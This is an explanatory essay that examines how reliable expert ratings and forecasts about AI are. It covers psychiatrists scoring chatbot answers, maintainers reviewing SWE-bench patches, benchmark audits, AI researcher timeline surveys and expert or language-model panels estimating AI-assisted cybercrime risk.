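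Some of the paper's other evidence is weaker than it looks. When Rater A gave a 4 for boundaries, Rater C gave a 2 in 96 percent of cases, but Rater C gave a 2 in 92 percent of all cases, so A's score made little difference. The correlation between boundaries and empathy scores was 0.05 for Rater C and 0.90 for Rater B. Because Rater C's boundaries scores barely varied, they had little chance of correlating with anything, so this gap is weak support for Jafari and colleagues' suggestion that the psychiatrists understood the relationship between the two scales differently.

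The paper also reports a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.20 for boundaries. This statistic compares disagreement about the same item with the disagreement expected if scores were shuffled across items and raters. Jafari and colleagues take the negative value to mean that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others scored low, but it could also result from some psychiatrists scoring consistently higher than others. For example, if three raters gave every answer a fixed score of 2, 3 and 4 respectively, alpha would be about −0.5, even though none of them ranked the answers in reverse.

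Rater C gave higher scores than the other raters for severity and likelihood of harm. According to the rubric, high scores on these scales mean less harm, so Rater C found the answers safer than the others did. The paper interprets these scores as showing that C found the answers more dangerous, and says this fits C's low scores for quality. A psychiatrist could reasonably think an answer harmless but cold, but that is not the philosophy the paper describes.

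The rubric may have caused some of the disagreement about boundaries. It describes a 2 as an answer that has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment, and a 4 as one that states its role clearly and recommends professional care when needed. An answer that recommends seeing a doctor, diagnoses nothing and has no disclaimer fits neither description. Asking raters separately whether the answer has a disclaimer and whether it recommends care would settle those facts, and the only remaining question would be whether a good answer needs both.

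Jafari and colleagues doubt that more training would help, since long discussions might produce conformity instead of better judgment. This worry is reasonable, because discussion in the hospital study mentioned earlier made two physicians agree with each other but not with other pairs. Even so, the remaining disagreement may not be principled.

Consistent differences between the psychiatrists also explain less of their disagreement about harm than about boundaries. If each psychiatrist had rated severity of harm at their own average for every answer, the scores would have been 0.27 points from their mean, but the actual figure was 0.48. The rest of the disagreement comes from opinions about particular answers or from noise. The study cannot separate these because nobody rated an answer twice, as Jafari and colleagues acknowledge.

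Suppose two psychiatrists' scores for harm correlate at 0.3. If each has a test-retest correlation of 0.9, the square-root rule from the first section implies that their settled opinions correlate at only 0.33, so they see the answers differently. If each has a test-retest correlation of 0.4, their settled opinions correlate at 0.75, and most of their apparent disagreement comes from inconsistency in each psychiatrist's own ratings. We can't tell from the interviews which case applies, because they took place after the rating, and someone explaining old scores may describe a more coherent philosophy than the one they used.

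In a better test, psychiatrists would write down their standards before they start, then rate some answers again weeks later. Another psychiatrist could also rate the answers using Rater C's written standard. If the scores matched C's, the standard would be coherent enough for someone else to follow. Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their approach in advance.

So far, there is good evidence that the psychiatrists held different principles about boundaries, but the evidence is much less certain for harm. Developers need to know whether raters disagree because of noise or because they hold different principles. Averaging more raters reduces noise, but if the raters differ in principle, someone has to decide which standard the chatbot should follow.

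### Counselling sessions and cancer research

Low agreement extends beyond these three psychiatrists. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026), 15 counselling experts rated 18 simulated sessions in Japanese, with language models playing both counsellor and client. Eleven of the experts had at least ten years of counselling experience. They all used scales from motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that draws out people's own reasons for change.

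The ICC for a single expert was between 0.20 and 0.26 on four of the five scales and 0.03 on the fifth, which measured how well the counsellor handled arguments against change. The experts had little to judge on that scale because the simulated clients seldom resisted.

Kiuchi and colleagues did not train the experts to use the scales consistently. They note that in earlier studies, formal training in this kind of rating took 39 to 40 hours and still left only fair agreement on some scales. Averaged across experts, the ratings were more reliable, with ICCs of 0.79 to 0.84 on the four better scales. The standard formula gives those figures for 15 raters, but only 8 to 10 experts rated each session. For nine raters, it gives 0.69 to 0.76.

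The names given to the three versions of the counsellor could have made the experts look more consistent than they were. Each version kept the same name (Moon, Star or Sun) throughout, so an expert who disliked Star in one set of sessions might have expected it to be poor in the next. New names for each set would have prevented this.

The panel could still detect a large difference. The experts gave an average overall score of 2.39 out of 5 to a version of the counsellor with only a minimal instruction, and 3.22 to a version that used the same model with detailed steps for running a session. Each version received 54 ratings, which is enough to detect a gap of this size even when individual ratings are unreliable.

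*Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) had six language models plan and carry out an analysis of genetic data to predict how lung-cancer patients would respond to immunotherapy. Each model did this with and without a package of instructions and tools for medical research. Two experts rated all 21 results without knowing which were produced with the package. This blinding was especially important because the package came from the company that employs Yao and colleagues.

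On a seven-point scale, results from the package averaged 5.50 for overall quality, and the others averaged 5.11. The two experts' scores for the same result differed by 0.67 points on average, more than the 0.39-point difference between the groups. The single-rater intraclass correlation (ICC) was −0.15. Negative estimates can occur when the results are of similar quality and the sample is small, so this does not mean the experts held opposite views.

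Yao and colleagues conclude that the difference was smaller than the noise in the ratings. This comparison is slightly misleading, because 0.67 applies to two ratings of one result, while 0.39 is the difference between averages over 9 and 12 results. Averages can reveal differences much smaller than the usual gap between two raters. A better reason for doubt is that the difference has a 95 percent interval of −0.04 to 0.90, so the package may have had no effect.

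The study also had four reviewers with some biomedical knowledge but no special expertise in this kind of analysis. For one model, Kimi K2.6, these reviewers scored results made with the package 1.68 points higher than those made without it, while the experts scored the two the same. Only three results came from that model, so chance could explain much of this difference. Still, it is a reason not to assume that specialists will like the same answers as other readers.

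### A stable ranking from inconsistent votes

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Ideation Arena*, collected enough ratings to rank 24 systems despite a similar lack of agreement. They recruited 105 computer-science researchers, from doctoral students to professors, to judge research proposals written by AI. In each comparison, a researcher saw two anonymous proposals on a topic in their field and chose the better one, called a tie, or said both were bad. The researchers made more than 6,000 comparisons, and at least two people judged 3,888 of the pairs.

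On those pairs, the researchers agreed about overall quality 56.8 percent of the time. Two people who ignored the proposals and chose verdicts at random, in the same proportions as the panel, would agree on about 41 percent of pairs, or 51 percent if a tie counts as half a vote for each side. Kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, is therefore only about 0.13 to 0.27.

The paper also reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61, which suggests much better agreement and is hard to reconcile with the 56.8 percent figure. If the repeated pairs had the same mix of verdicts as the whole dataset, that percentage would give an alpha of at most about 0.4. The percentage seems the safer guide to how often two researchers agree.

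Yet the ranking barely changed when Chen, Zhao and colleagues removed half the researchers at random. Over 200 repetitions, the new rankings had an average correlation of 0.98 with the original. With 24 systems, this means a typical system moved by one or two places.

That test somewhat overstates the ranking's stability because the half of the researchers who were kept also contributed to the full ranking. If the two halves were equally reliable, a correlation of 0.98 between one half's ranking and the full ranking would imply a correlation of about 0.92 between the two halves. A typical system would then move by about three places, so the ranking would still be fairly stable.

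Inconsistent votes can produce a stable ranking because a leaderboard combines many of them. Suppose researchers prefer the better of two systems in 60 percent of comparisons, with independent errors. The majority would then favor the better system about 85 percent of the time with 25 votes and about 98 percent with 101 votes. Each system in Ideation Arena took part in at least 434 comparisons.

The large differences between the systems also helped. Chen, Zhao and colleagues summarised the votes as Elo ratings, a method from chess in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often each side wins. The best system had 1,294 points and the worst 675, so the best should win about 97 percent of their comparisons. The top two systems were only 17 points apart, which predicts a win rate of 52.5 percent for the higher-rated one. Separating those two with 95 percent confidence would take around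 1,500 direct comparisons. The leaderboard is therefore a poor guide to which of two neighbouring systems is better, though it is good at showing which systems are far apart.

### Why a shared preference survives

Suppose two systems write equally good proposals, but one system's are longer, and every researcher slightly prefers longer proposals. If the longer proposal wins 56 percent of comparisons, more votes won't bring its win rate back to 50 percent. The 95 percent interval would be roughly 52 to 60 percent after 500 comparisons and 55 to 57 percent after 5,000. The ranking would become more stable but still be wrong. Removing half the researchers wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the other half would share the preference.

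This may have happened to some extent in Ideation Arena. Among systems with similar ratings, researchers preferred the longer proposal in 55.8 percent of comparisons of overall quality. When Chen, Zhao and colleagues adjusted the ranking for length, the new ranking had a correlation of 0.84 with the original, which means a typical system moved about four places. Adjusting for length changed the ranking more than removing half the researchers did.

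The adjusted ranking is not necessarily more accurate. A proposal that describes its experiments and methods in detail will usually be longer, and researchers have good reason to prefer it. Adjusting for length may therefore also remove real differences in quality from the ranking. A better test would give researchers two versions of the same proposal, one padded with sentences that add nothing, and count how often they preferred the padded version.

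Chen, Zhao and colleagues ruled out a large position bias. They randomly assigned the proposals to positions A and B, so neither position should have had better proposals. On overall quality, A won 44.4 percent of comparisons and B won 45.0 percent. With about 6,000 comparisons, a lean of more than about 3 percentage points towards either position is unlikely. On specificity, B led by 2.9 points, which may be a small bias or a chance result among the five qualities rated.

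This is better evidence about experts than the crowdworker experiments, and it suggests that researchers have little position bias when they compare proposals carefully. It doesn't show how often individual researchers would change their minds if the order of a pair were reversed, because changes in opposite directions would cancel out.

### Reviewing merged code again

Software maintainers decide which changes to accept into a project. In March 2026, METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, used maintainers to check scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. For each problem, an AI agent proposes a change to the code, called a patch, which then passes or fails automated tests.

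METR recruited four maintainers from three of the projects. They reviewed 296 patches written by AI agents and 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged into their software. The maintainers did not know which patches came from AI. They either approved each patch or asked for changes, as they would in their normal work.

The maintainers approved only 68 percent of the 47 merged human patches, with a 95 percent interval of about 54 to 80 percent. They still saw some value in the rejected patches, and on average they judged the human patches to be 90 percent of the way to acceptable. When a patch is that close, a small difference in judgment can reverse the verdict, as with wine scores near a medal threshold.

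METR uses the 68 percent approval rate for human patches to adjust the agents' scores. If maintainers approve an agent's patches for 34 percent of problems, METR divides this by 0.68 and reports 50 percent, which means the agent's patches were approved half as often as human patches under the same review. The automated test scores need no adjustment because all the human patches passed the tests.

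Before this adjustment, the agents' scores were 34.9 percentage points lower on average with maintainers than with the tests. Afterwards, they were 24.2 points lower. Together, these figures imply that the tests accepted patches for about 58 percent of problems and the maintainers for about 23 percent, which the adjustment raises to 33 percent. (METR counted patches that failed the tests as rejected by the maintainers too.)

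METR's intervals leave out the uncertainty in the 68 percent approval rate for human patches. If the true rate were 54 percent, the adjusted gap would be about 15 points, and if it were 80 percent, the gap would be about 29 points. The maintainers were probably stricter than the tests in either case, but METR's standard error of 2.7 points understates the uncertainty in the size of the gap.

The adjustment also assumes that maintainers sometimes reject good patches but never approve bad ones. Call the share of good patches g, the chance of approving a good patch a, and the chance of approving a bad one b. Then

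share approved = a × g + b × (1 − g).

If maintainers approve 68 percent of good patches and no bad ones, an approval rate of 34 percent means that half the patches are good, which is the result METR's method gives. If maintainers also approve 10 percent of bad patches by mistake, only 41 percent are good. The adjustment can therefore overstate how many of the agents' patches are good, even if it corrects perfectly for wrongly rejected patches.

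### Why this was not a test-retest

METR's maintainers may not have been the people who originally merged the patches. They also worked on old versions of the projects, and standards may have changed since. The results therefore do not establish that maintainers contradict themselves a third of the time.

The maintainers had less information too. They couldn't use the automatic checks that normally run on new code, though METR told them that the patches had passed tests. Maintainers and contributors usually discuss a patch and revise it, so a request for changes is often a step towards merging, but in METR's study it was the final verdict. Other conditions may have made approval more likely. METR told the maintainers to ignore whether a patch included its own tests, and they could have recognised a patch that their project had already merged.

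Another limitation is that every human patch in the study had already been approved once, so the study could not show how often maintainers would reverse a rejection. The duplicated NeurIPS papers showed reversals in both directions, which made it possible to calculate kappa. To do the same, METR would have needed to include human patches that the projects had rejected.

METR's study does not measure agreement between maintainers. Two of them worked on the same project, but METR divided the patches between them, so no patch received two reviews. The other two projects, pytest and Sphinx, had one maintainer each. After adjustment, the gap between tests and maintainers was 43 points for pytest and 23 for Sphinx. The pytest maintainer may have been stricter, or the pytest tests may have let through more bad patches. A second review of even 40 patches would have given a rough estimate of how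 much the results depend on the reviewer.

METR checked for one order effect. Maintainers saw the same problem several times with patches from different agents, so they might have become harsher or more lenient as they got to know it. METR divided the reviews into waves, with each problem appearing at most once per wave, and tested whether the approval rate changed across waves. The approval rate rose by 1.6 percentage points per wave, well within the range of chance.

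This is one of the few direct checks on experts who evaluate AI, but it can't rule out a moderate effect. The 95 percent interval runs from a fall of about 6 points per wave to a rise of about 9, and either could add up over several waves. It also doesn't show whether experts rate a patch lower because the previous one was excellent.

### Experts checking the tests

Experts also decide whether the problems in a benchmark are fair. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 because an earlier version of the benchmark contained many bad problems. It had software engineers review 1,699 problems, with three engineers judging each one independently. The new benchmark consists of 500 problems that passed this review.

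OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second check of the benchmark, covering 138 of its 500 problems. These were chosen because OpenAI's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4 percent), all of which had passed the 2024 review.

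In 49 of the 82 problems, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions. One problem was to change how a program reads type information, but its tests required a new function called "get_annotation", a name that was not in the description. In another 26, the tests also checked for things that were not in the description. For example, one description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, while the tests covered three. The remaining seven had other faults.

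The 59 percent figure applies only to the 138 problems that OpenAI audited, not to all of SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI chose problems that a strong model often failed, and impossible problems are bound to be common among those. If the other 362 problems were all sound, 82 of the 500, or 16 percent, would be faulty. The true share is probably higher, but we can't tell from this audit by how much.

Choosing problems that models fail also means the audit finds mainly tests that reject good solutions. Tests that accept bad solutions let models pass, so their problems are likely to be left out. METR's maintainers found many bad patches that had passed the tests, including some that did not fix the reported fault.

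OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. It later audited that benchmark and found serious faults in about 30 percent of the 731 public problems, according to the technology site NeuronFeed. Overly strict tests were again among the main faults. This figure is a better estimate of an overall fault rate than the 59 percent for SWE-bench Verified because it covers the whole public set, not only the problems that a model failed.

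### The auditors are raters too

An audit is also a set of expert ratings, and a later verdict is not necessarily better. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, checked SWE-bench Verified and estimated that 5 to 10 percent of the problems, or 25 to 50, were invalid, while OpenAI found at least 82.

Part of the difference may come from what each group considered a fault. Epoch AI notes that its estimate would move towards 5 percent with a looser criterion, or if reviewers relied more on the conventions of each project. An engineer who knows a project well may think a function's name was easy to guess, while another may think it unfair to test for any name missing from the description. Both can understand the facts and still give different verdicts, like the psychiatrists who disagreed about disclaimers.

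METR's maintainers reviewed patches that automated tests had rejected for 27 problems, and found a valid patch for only one problem. This result can be consistent with OpenAI's finding that many tests are too strict. METR did not choose the patches at random, and with only 27 problems, the 95 percent interval for the share with a valid patch runs from about 1 to 18 percent. A test can also be too strict without having wrongly rejected any of the few patches the maintainers saw.

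The number of reviewers also affects how many faults are found. If each engineer independently has a 20 percent chance of spotting a subtle fault, the chance that at least one will spot it is 49 percent with three engineers and 74 percent with six. The experts of 2024 could therefore have missed many faults without being careless.

More reviewers also raise more false alarms. If each engineer wrongly objects to 5 percent of sound problems, at least one of three will object to 14 percent of them, and at least one of six will object to 26 percent. OpenAI's second team should have removed some of these objections. But knowing that a colleague has already found a fault may anchor a reviewer, and OpenAI does not say in its account whether the second team knew this, or how often the engineers agreed with one another.

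Expectations could also have affected the audit. An engineer who knows that a strong model repeatedly failed a problem has a reason to look for faults in the problem. That knowledge can help, because a correct solution that fails the tests makes a hidden fault obvious, but it can also make a difficult, fair problem look broken. OpenAI also has an interest in the outcome, since faulty tests make its models look less capable than they are.

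The models' later results offer a partial check on the engineers' judgments. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Either the model had learned the answers in training, or some of the problems were more solvable than the engineers thought. OpenAI favours the first explanation. Its evidence includes a case in which the model's reasoning mentioned the software version that introduced a setting the tests required but the problem description omitted, though one such case does not show that the model had memorised the answers to all 31.

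Organisers could measure a future audit's reliability with little extra work. They could mix in some problems with planted faults and others that several maintainers had already judged sound, then count the misses and false alarms. They could also send a random sample of problems to a second group of engineers who had not seen the first group's verdicts. Including problems that models usually solve would help them find tests that are too easy to pass.

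## Surveys and risk estimates from AI experts

Researchers cannot check the accuracy of experts' estimates of when machines will outperform people, or of how much AI will help criminals, because nobody knows the right answer. They can still test whether experts' answers are consistent, for example by asking about the same belief in two ways. A benchmark audit does allow a check on accuracy, because its organisers can plant faults and count how many the engineers find.

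### Asking for a year or a probability

A person's beliefs about when something will happen can be drawn as a curve of the probability that it will have happened by each year. Researchers can ask for the probability that it will happen within a chosen time, such as 20 years, or for the number of years it will take the probability to reach a chosen level, such as 50 percent. Someone who answers "50 percent" to the first question should answer "20 years" to the second.

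*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. The survey worded its timing questions in two ways. A randomly chosen half of the researchers gave probabilities for fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The other half gave the number of years until the probability reached 10, 50 and 90 percent. The main question was about "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

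Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, then averaged the curves. Among researchers who gave probabilities, the average curve reached 50 percent after 34 years. Among those who gave years, it reached 50 percent after 17. If the chance of arrival is the same every year, these two answers imply very different futures:

| Time from the survey | Probability if 50% is 17 years away | Probability if 50% is 34 years away |
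|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 33% | 18% |
| 20 years | 56% | 33% |
| 50 years | 87% | 64% |

Because the assignment was random, the gap must come mostly from the questions or the analysis. The analysis could contribute because some people who give probabilities never reach 50 percent. If someone says 5, 10 and 30 percent for the three periods, the date when they would reach 50 percent is extrapolated from the fitted curve.

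The gap between answers to the two versions shows a bias, because surveying more people would not remove it. Each person answered only one version, so the result does not show how many researchers would contradict themselves. That could be measured by asking the same people both versions, some weeks apart. Grace and colleagues do not know which version is more accurate, so they weight both equally, which puts the 50 percent date at 2047.

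These 2023 forecasts are now more useful as evidence about framing than about when such machines will arrive. Changing the wording of the question shifted the forecast by 17 years, more than the 13 years by which the combined forecast had moved since the previous survey in 2022. Comparing surveys that use the same mix of questions is safer than relying on any single date, because much of the framing effect should cancel out.

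*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) found a similar effect in an earlier survey, conducted in 2019. The survey asked nearly 300 researchers about a slightly weaker standard, machines that do more than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks better than the typical paid worker. Researchers asked for years predicted arrival 57 percent sooner than those asked for probabilities. In an analysis that included the researchers' backgrounds and features of the survey, the version of the question was the only significant predictor.

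### Beliefs about AI experience

A more recent study, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025), seems to contradict this. In May 2024, the researchers asked 582 AI researchers and 825 members of the American public when an AI system would have subjective experience, meaning that it could perceive or feel. Some people gave probabilities for fixed dates and others gave years. After fitting curves to the answers, Dreksler and colleagues found no significant difference between the two versions of the question (p = 0.88).

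That test appears to combine researchers with the public. Its statistic, 154,202, is larger than 582 people split into two groups of similar size could produce. It therefore provides little evidence about whether framing affects researchers in particular.

The researchers' original answers are also inconsistent about the end of the century. In the version that asked for years, the median date for a 90 percent probability was 2100, which means half of those researchers thought the probability would be at least 90 percent by then. The median answer for 2100 in the other version should therefore also have been 90 percent, but it was 70 percent. The two versions were compatible for 2034.

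Dreksler and colleagues point out that this is likely because people who had to give years could not answer "never". In a separate question, half the researchers put the chance that AI will never have subjective experience at 10 percent or more. Someone who puts it at 30 percent cannot truthfully name a year by which AI is 90 percent likely to have subjective experience, and may write down a distant date just to finish the question. Adding a "never" option would easily fix this.

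### Tasks, occupations and risks

Grace and colleagues also asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance of this by 2116, 69 years later than the forecast for every *task*. The gap is odd because an occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do nearly every occupation.

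The research group AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The dates were 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio. Both dates had moved earlier, but they were still 56 years apart.

This comparison is harder to interpret than the one between years and probabilities, because more than one word changed. In the 2023 survey, only the question about tasks told researchers to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, researchers had to consider specific jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and name one that machines would take over last. Thinking about a difficult job could have made full automation seem further away. Removing the questions about specific jobs for a random half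 of the researchers asked about occupations would test this explanation. Some researchers may also have estimated when employers would replace people, although the question asked only when machines would be capable of the work.

Wording may matter less for some questions about catastrophe. In the 2024 round, researchers answering one version of a question gave an average probability of 18.3 percent that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Portfolio reports that the average across three versions of the question was 18.2 percent. Unless very few people answered the other two versions, their combined average must also have been about 18 percent. One could still have been higher and the other lower, and the estimate could be inaccurate even if all three versions agreed.

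The choice of average matters more here because some researchers gave very high probabilities in answer to the first version, which raised the mean well above the median of 10 percent. The survey had a response rate of about 10 percent, and its organisers think it underrepresents researchers at leading AI companies.

Researchers can also misreport survey answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* presents a panel of AI experts who make repeated forecasts. One question asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been closest to a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23 percent, which the institute first reported as the probability of that scenario before correcting the wording. These are different because an expert could be certain that 23 percent of the panel will choose "rapid" and therefore certain that most will not.

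### The same researchers three years later

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues also resurveyed people who had taken part in a 2016 survey. They could match 49 researchers who answered the same version of the question both times. Based on their 2016 answers, the group's combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2062. Based on their 2019 answers, that date moved to 2076.

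This 14-year shift was not statistically significant in a sample of only 49 people. Two larger groups gave nearly the same date, 2058 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2019 survey. The shift could therefore be chance, and it is weak evidence that researchers in general had become more cautious.

Even a real shift in forecasts would differ from a wine judge's inconsistency, because the judge tasted the same wine each time, while AI research changed between 2016 and 2019. A researcher could have had good reasons to change their forecast, such as progress in one area and disappointment in another. Someone who gave the same date after three years might have ignored the evidence.

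A forecast date can also move because time passes. Suppose a researcher thinks that the chance of arrival is the same every year and that there is a 50 percent chance of arrival within 46 years. In 2016, that puts the 50 percent date at 2062. In 2019, if the machines have not arrived and the researcher's view is unchanged, the date is 2065. This effect alone could account for about three of the 14 years.

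A shorter gap would leave respondents less time to learn, but important news can arrive within weeks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey that opened on 20 April 2026. Respondents forecast, among other things, how long a software task AI could complete with 80 percent success by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a new model to the relevant benchmark. Someone who answered in April and again in mid-May would have had good reason to change their forecast.

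To measure inconsistency, researchers could repeat a few questions after two weeks and ask each expert what they had learned in between. They could also include questions on which no news is likely. They would need to compare individual answers, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out in a combined forecast.

### Estimating how much AI helps attackers

Safety assessments need more specific estimates than these surveys provide. A developer deciding whether to release a model may want to know how many more cyberattacks would succeed if criminals could use it. Experiments can answer part of this question, but assessors often ask experts about the rest.

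In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tested a structured way to elicit risk estimates from experts in a two-hour pilot workshop. They used the IDEA procedure (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate), a version of the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates in rounds and see one another's answers in between.

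The cybersecurity experts considered a criminal group trying to create malware to attack a large company. The organisers told them that the group had a 25 percent chance of success without AI, then described five tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of hacking puzzles. The fastest human teams had needed 7 minutes for the easiest task and five and a half hours for the hardest. For each task, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that was the hardest task the group's language model could solve.

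The procedure went as follows for each task:

1. **Investigate.** Each expert read about the task and recorded an estimate with a short reason. They had seven and a half minutes.
2. **Discuss.** The experts looked at the other estimates in their group and discussed them for five minutes. They were supposed to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, without having to agree.
3. **Estimate.** Each expert gave a second estimate.
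4. **Aggregate.** The researchers combined the second estimates mathematically.

The discussion may have corrected at least one misunderstanding. On the easiest task, one expert's estimate fell from 75 percent to 30 percent, close to everyone else's. But the experts worked in two separate groups, which reached different conclusions about what solving the puzzles would mean. Group A thought that an AI able to solve the hard puzzles would help criminals who lacked technical skill. Group B thought that real malware development was too messy for success at isolated puzzles to matter much.

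The individual estimates, which Murray and colleagues published, show what happened on the fourth task:

| | First estimates | Second estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 55%, 40%, 60% | 60%, 55%, 60% |
| Group B | 35%, 32% | 33%, 33% |
| Gap between the group averages | 18 points | 25 points |

Discussion brought estimates within each group closer together but widened the gap between the groups. Only five experts were left on this task, so the gap could easily have grown by chance. Even so, if the organisers had put everyone in Group B, they would have seen near-perfect agreement on 33 percent and no sign that other experts would estimate 58 percent.

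### Nine experts and fifty estimates each

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the procedure to a full model of ransomware attacks on small businesses. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached took part. In this study, the experts worked in their own time before and after an online discussion led by experienced forecasters.

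The model calculates the expected harm per year as

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack.

It splits the chance of success into steps, such as getting into a network and running malicious code. With ten factors and five benchmark tasks for each, every expert had to make about 50 estimates. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between them.

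To combine the answers, a computer repeatedly picked an expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's stated range, and calculated the harm. Because each run used only one expert's answers, the spread of results reflects both disagreement between the experts and each expert's own uncertainty. Averaging their best guesses would have hidden both.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the amount of damage, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the AI in the question became more capable. Murray and colleagues caution that part of the difference may arise because a probability cannot exceed 100 percent, while the number of attackers has no obvious limit.

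Disagreements about quantities compound because the model multiplies them. If one expert's estimates for attackers, attempts and damage are each twice another's, the first expert's estimate of total harm will be eight times as high, even if they agree on the chance of success. An assessor with limited time should therefore look for data on these quantities before asking experts to refine their probabilities.

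Some answers suggest that experts did not use all the information they had. One expert seems to have ignored the no-AI baseline, giving a value three times lower, which would imply that AI hinders criminals. Another gave identical estimates for one factor across all five benchmark tasks, despite their differing difficulty. The expert may have stopped paying attention after dozens of similar questions, or may have shared Group B's view of hacking puzzles and believed that solving harder ones would not affect that factor. The expert's written reasons would help distinguish these explanations better than the numbers do.

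Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guess was far from the group's average, since knowing that colleagues disagree is some reason to be less certain. The correlation between the width of an expert's range and their distance from the average varied from 0.08 to 0.80, with a mean of 0.38. Some experts therefore seemed to adjust their confidence sensibly while others hardly did, though comparing estimates with the group's average doesn't show whether they were accurate.

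### Which biases does the procedure reduce?

In the IDEA procedure, private first estimates should stop experts from following whoever speaks first. Discussion should expose misread questions, and asking for the lowest and highest plausible values should reduce overconfidence. Both studies cite earlier research in support of the method, including evidence that discussion improves accuracy.

Neither study tested these benefits for AI risk. All the experts went through the same steps, so there was no comparison group that answered without discussion or gave ranges in another format. Nobody knows the true chance that AI will help a criminal group succeed, so the researchers could not tell whether the second estimates were more accurate than the first.

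The pilot also showed that the procedure does not prevent every problem. After the workshop, the researchers found that two experts had misunderstood the question, and removed their answers. Some participants said they had felt inclined to raise their estimate with each new task because the tasks came in order of difficulty. This may have been an order effect, but it may also have been good reasoning, since an AI that can solve harder tasks should be at least as useful to an attacker. Giving each expert the tasks in a different random order would help distinguish between these explanations.

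The 25 percent baseline may also have been an anchor. Several first estimates were only slightly above it, including 25.1 and 25.5 percent. These answers are not necessarily biased, because an expert who thinks AI adds almost nothing should stay close to the baseline. A survey could test for this with random assignment, as in the trial of anchoring among peer reviewers, for example by telling a random half of the experts the baseline only after they had made a first estimate.

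### Language models as panelists

Expert panels are slow and expensive, so researchers have tried using language models in their place. In the ransomware study, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five cybersecurity experts, such as a malware specialist or an intelligence analyst. Its probabilities were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70 percent lower. Because the study multiplied these estimates together to calculate total harm, the human experts' estimate of the increase in harm could be more than ten times the model's.

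Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, examined this approach more thoroughly. Each panel had five invented experts, all played by the same language model. The panelists gave estimates and reasons, read an anonymous summary of the discussion, and revised their answers. The main tests used GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1.

Lorenz and Fritz first checked the panels against known answers. They hid one AI agent's score on a cybersecurity benchmark, showed the panel the scores of the other agents, and asked it to predict the missing one. Across three benchmarks, predictions and real scores correlated at 0.91 to 0.98, and the average error was between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points. Predicting the other agents' average score would have given errors of 12 to 20 points.

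They then withheld evidence to see whether the predictions got worse, as they should if the panel was using it. Without the names of the agents or the benchmark, the correlation on Cybench fell from 0.97 to −0.22. The test tends to produce a negative correlation when a panel is guessing, because hiding a high score lowers the average of the rest, and a panel that guesses near this average will guess lowest for the best agents. The names of the agents accounted for most of the difference, which suggests that the panels relied on what they knew about each agent's abilities. This knowledge helps predict benchmark scores, but it may not help much in estimating how many criminals will attempt an attack.

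The third check compared the models' estimates with those of human panels, including the panels in both cybersecurity studies above. On the pilot's questions, GPT-5.1 differed from Group A by 5 points on average, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. If the organisers had recruited only Group B, the same model would have appeared to match experts much less closely. On the ransomware questions, the model panels were close to the human experts on probabilities but diverged on the numbers of attackers and attempts.

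Lorenz and Fritz also repeated a study of how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. For 2050, in a high-warming scenario, both models gave a median of about 65 millimetres, compared with 120 from the human experts. For 2300, the two models' estimates differed by a factor of 2.6.

One disagreement between the language-model panels and the human experts came from the wording of the question. The briefing for the ransomware study put the share of victims who pay at 30 percent and the amount they pay at 550,000 dollars. The question was about the amount paid by victims who pay, but four of the five panelists in each panel multiplied the two figures and started from 165,000 dollars. When Lorenz and Fritz stated the question more clearly, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6 percent of the human median at every level of AI capability. Language models on a panel can therefore agree closely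 because they have all misread the question in the same way, though rerunning the panel made this mistake easy to find and correct.

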